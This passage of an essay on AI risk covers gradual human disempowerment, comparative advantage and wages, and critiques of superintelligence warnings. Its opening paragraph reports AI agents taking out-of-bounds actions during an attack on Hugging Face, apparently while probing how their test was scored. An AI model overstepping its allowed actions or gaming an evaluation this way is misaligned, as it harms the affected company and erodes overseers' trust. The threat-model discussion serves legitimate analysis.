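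LeCun's reply assumes that designers can reliably build in the safeguards. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote that AI is "grown more than designed". Developers repeat a simple optimisation step a vast number of times, and the result sometimes surprises them. He says that during the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI's agents kept to a rule against tricking people but took other actions that were out of bounds and against the spirit of their training. METR investigated and thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how their test was scored. Even if LeCun is right that AI has no urge to dominate, it could still break into a company while trying to do well in a test.

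### Gradual disempowerment

People could lose control even if no AI tried to take it and no single system could outthink a government. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. People influence them visibly by voting and shopping, and less visibly by doing the work. Payments for labour have stayed near 60% of American output for over a century, and consumer spending, which mostly depends on wages, is around 70%. A government that wants tax revenue has to keep its workers reasonably healthy and educated, and one that wants to crush a protest needs soldiers who will obey. Kulveit and colleagues think we overlook this influence because we have never seen a society without it.

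In a hypothetical country, the tax office, the police and the largest employers each replace most of their staff with AI because it works better and costs less. Every system does what its owner asks. Firms that keep people in charge of each decision lose business to faster rivals, and the government fears falling behind its neighbours if it restricts AI. After 20 years, most tax revenue comes from AI companies. Elections still take place, but a strike would stop very little, and ministers can't explain the laws their AI systems draft.

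Each loss can make the next more likely. Companies that gain from automation have more money to lobby against limits on it. If the state supports people who have lost their jobs, they come to depend on it at the same time as it stops needing them. AI-run police might also detect a protest before it grew large enough to worry officials.

"Rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue rather than taxes on their citizens' work, offer a partial precedent. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the tokens AI models process, argues that such states have little reason to look after their people. It exaggerates in claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi citizens have little say in government, but many have benefited from public jobs and subsidies paid for by oil, so a loss of control need not bring a loss of welfare. Norway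 was already a stable democracy when it found large oil fields in 1969, and it has remained one. That supports the paper's advice to pass the tax before governments lose their reasons to look after citizens.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of output and people receive 60 of them. If output grows tenfold and people's share falls to 10%, their income rises to 100 units, but AI systems, or the few people who own them, direct nearly everything else. This disempowerment would be relative, but it could become absolute if competition from data centres and factories for land and energy made food and housing prices rise faster than people's incomes.

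David Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, offered historical parallels in an interview with Wiblin. The English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings who once had absolute power became figureheads. The aristocrats fit the theory better than the kings, whose loss of power was hardly a quiet drift. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, and later monarchs gave up power knowing what had happened to them.

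### Would people still be worth employing?

The main economic objection relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can write 100 reports or hold ten advice sessions, while a person can write one report or hold one session. The AI gives up ten reports for each session it holds, while the person gives up only one. The two can therefore produce more in total if the person holds sessions and the AI writes reports.

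Comparative advantage guarantees that the person has something useful to do, but not that it will pay enough to live on. If an hour of the AI's time costs £50, it can hold sessions for £5 each, so a person doing equally good work can charge no more than £5 an hour. If the cost of the AI's time falls to £5 an hour, the person earns at most 50p, even though their comparative advantage hasn't changed. Wages would hold up better if chips stayed scarce, which would keep the AI's time expensive, or if clients preferred to talk to a human.

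Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, addresses the most common reply to his argument that AGI would not make human labour worthless. The reply is that horses must have had some comparative advantage over engines, yet most of them lost their work and their numbers collapsed. Unlike people, horses couldn't own shares or vote for pensions, so their example is a better guide to people's economic value than to their welfare.

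Firms also bear the cost of coordinating people with machines, which the simple example ignores. In the economic model in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), complete unemployment occurs when firms gain nothing from hiring anyone, even at the lowest wage people would accept. Depending on how well AI coordinates, firms may reduce their human staff gradually, or AI-run firms may become cheaper than human-run ones and suddenly replace them. The paper suggests that unemployment could rise slowly and then jump. In the model in *The enrichment paradox* (2026), people who hand one skill to AI can put the time into another, but both skills collapse once AI is good at both. Neither model is evidence that these outcomes will happen, but both show that comparative advantage may protect people only for a while.

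### Could people keep control anyway?

People who earn no wages could still own AI systems. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson points out that AI's profits would go to its human owners, and that governments could tax any income AIs earned for themselves at more than 50%. He accepts that this could concentrate wealth and power among very few people. But he doubts that everyone would lose control if AI did what its users wanted, because the leaders of a few countries and companies would have truthful advisers and strong reasons to stop before that happened. He guesses that this outcome is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

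The difference may not matter much to someone who owns no shares and leads no country. Ownership also depends on a state to enforce it, and an owner who can't understand what a company is doing may control it only in name, as the British king controls His Majesty's Revenue and Customs.

Davidson also questions whether handing over decisions is bad. If an AI's goals really match people's and it is better at achieving them, letting it decide could give people more influence over how things turn out. A patient under anaesthetic has made this kind of choice, but will wake up and can complain. A society might find it hard to take back decisions that nobody still knew how to make.

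The legal paper *How to Count AIs* (2026) answers that people will keep the power to vote, choose representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues also expect people to keep these powers formally, but worry that the powers will matter less. Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes the stronger objection that theories of gradual disempowerment leave out conflict. They describe a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition, whereas people have often organised to resist or redirect new technology. He thinks the biggest disruption may come before very capable AI arrives, as people react to its approach. The Sanders-Casar bill is an early sign of such a reaction. Resistance makes a smooth decline less likely, but it doesn't guarantee that those resisting will win.

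### Who benefits from talk of superintelligence?

Much of the discussion in 2026 came from people who build AI. Pachocki warned in September of "an alien intellect exceeding our own", and two months later Wang cautioned against handing society over to superintelligence. Pachocki believes AI can become very useful or very dangerous once it surpasses enough human abilities, even if it doesn't surpass all of them. He treats the other senses of second place as open problems. He wants people to stay in control, to prevent a few of them from gaining extreme power, and to give being human a value that does not depend on work. He hopes companies will voluntarily slow down until they share safety standards. OpenAI is nevertheless building an automated AI researcher, which he sees as the only way to stay at the frontier.

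O'Sullivan, who lectures at University College Cork, had criticised this combination of warning and building nine months earlier. He calls talk of superintelligence "a strategy for power". He argues that companies that warn of catastrophe present themselves as the only responsible guardians, which helps them attract investment and avoid ordinary regulation, while politicians pay less attention to warehouse workers whose movements an algorithm controls, or to people living near polluting data centres. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, complains that some AI safety circles take the arrival of superintelligence on faith. He compares them to geneticists who plan for living dinosaurs without explaining how anyone would create one.

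The companies' interest is a good reason not to take their word for what their systems can do, but it isn't evidence that the systems can't do it. Turing had nothing to sell in 1951, and Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely about the risks. A commentary on Pachocki's essay, also headed *An Alien Mind*, replies that events have so far been consistent with the laboratories' warnings. That is fair for progress in mathematics and hacking, which outsiders can partly check, but much less so for predictions about who will control the future.

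O'Sullivan proposes instead that the public decide which systems to build and where to use them. He argues that citizens can decide whether the police should use a neural network to predict crime without understanding how it learns, just as they can debate transport policy without understanding engines. They would exercise control without expertise, like a patient refusing an operation, but they would need honest information about what each choice was likely to do.
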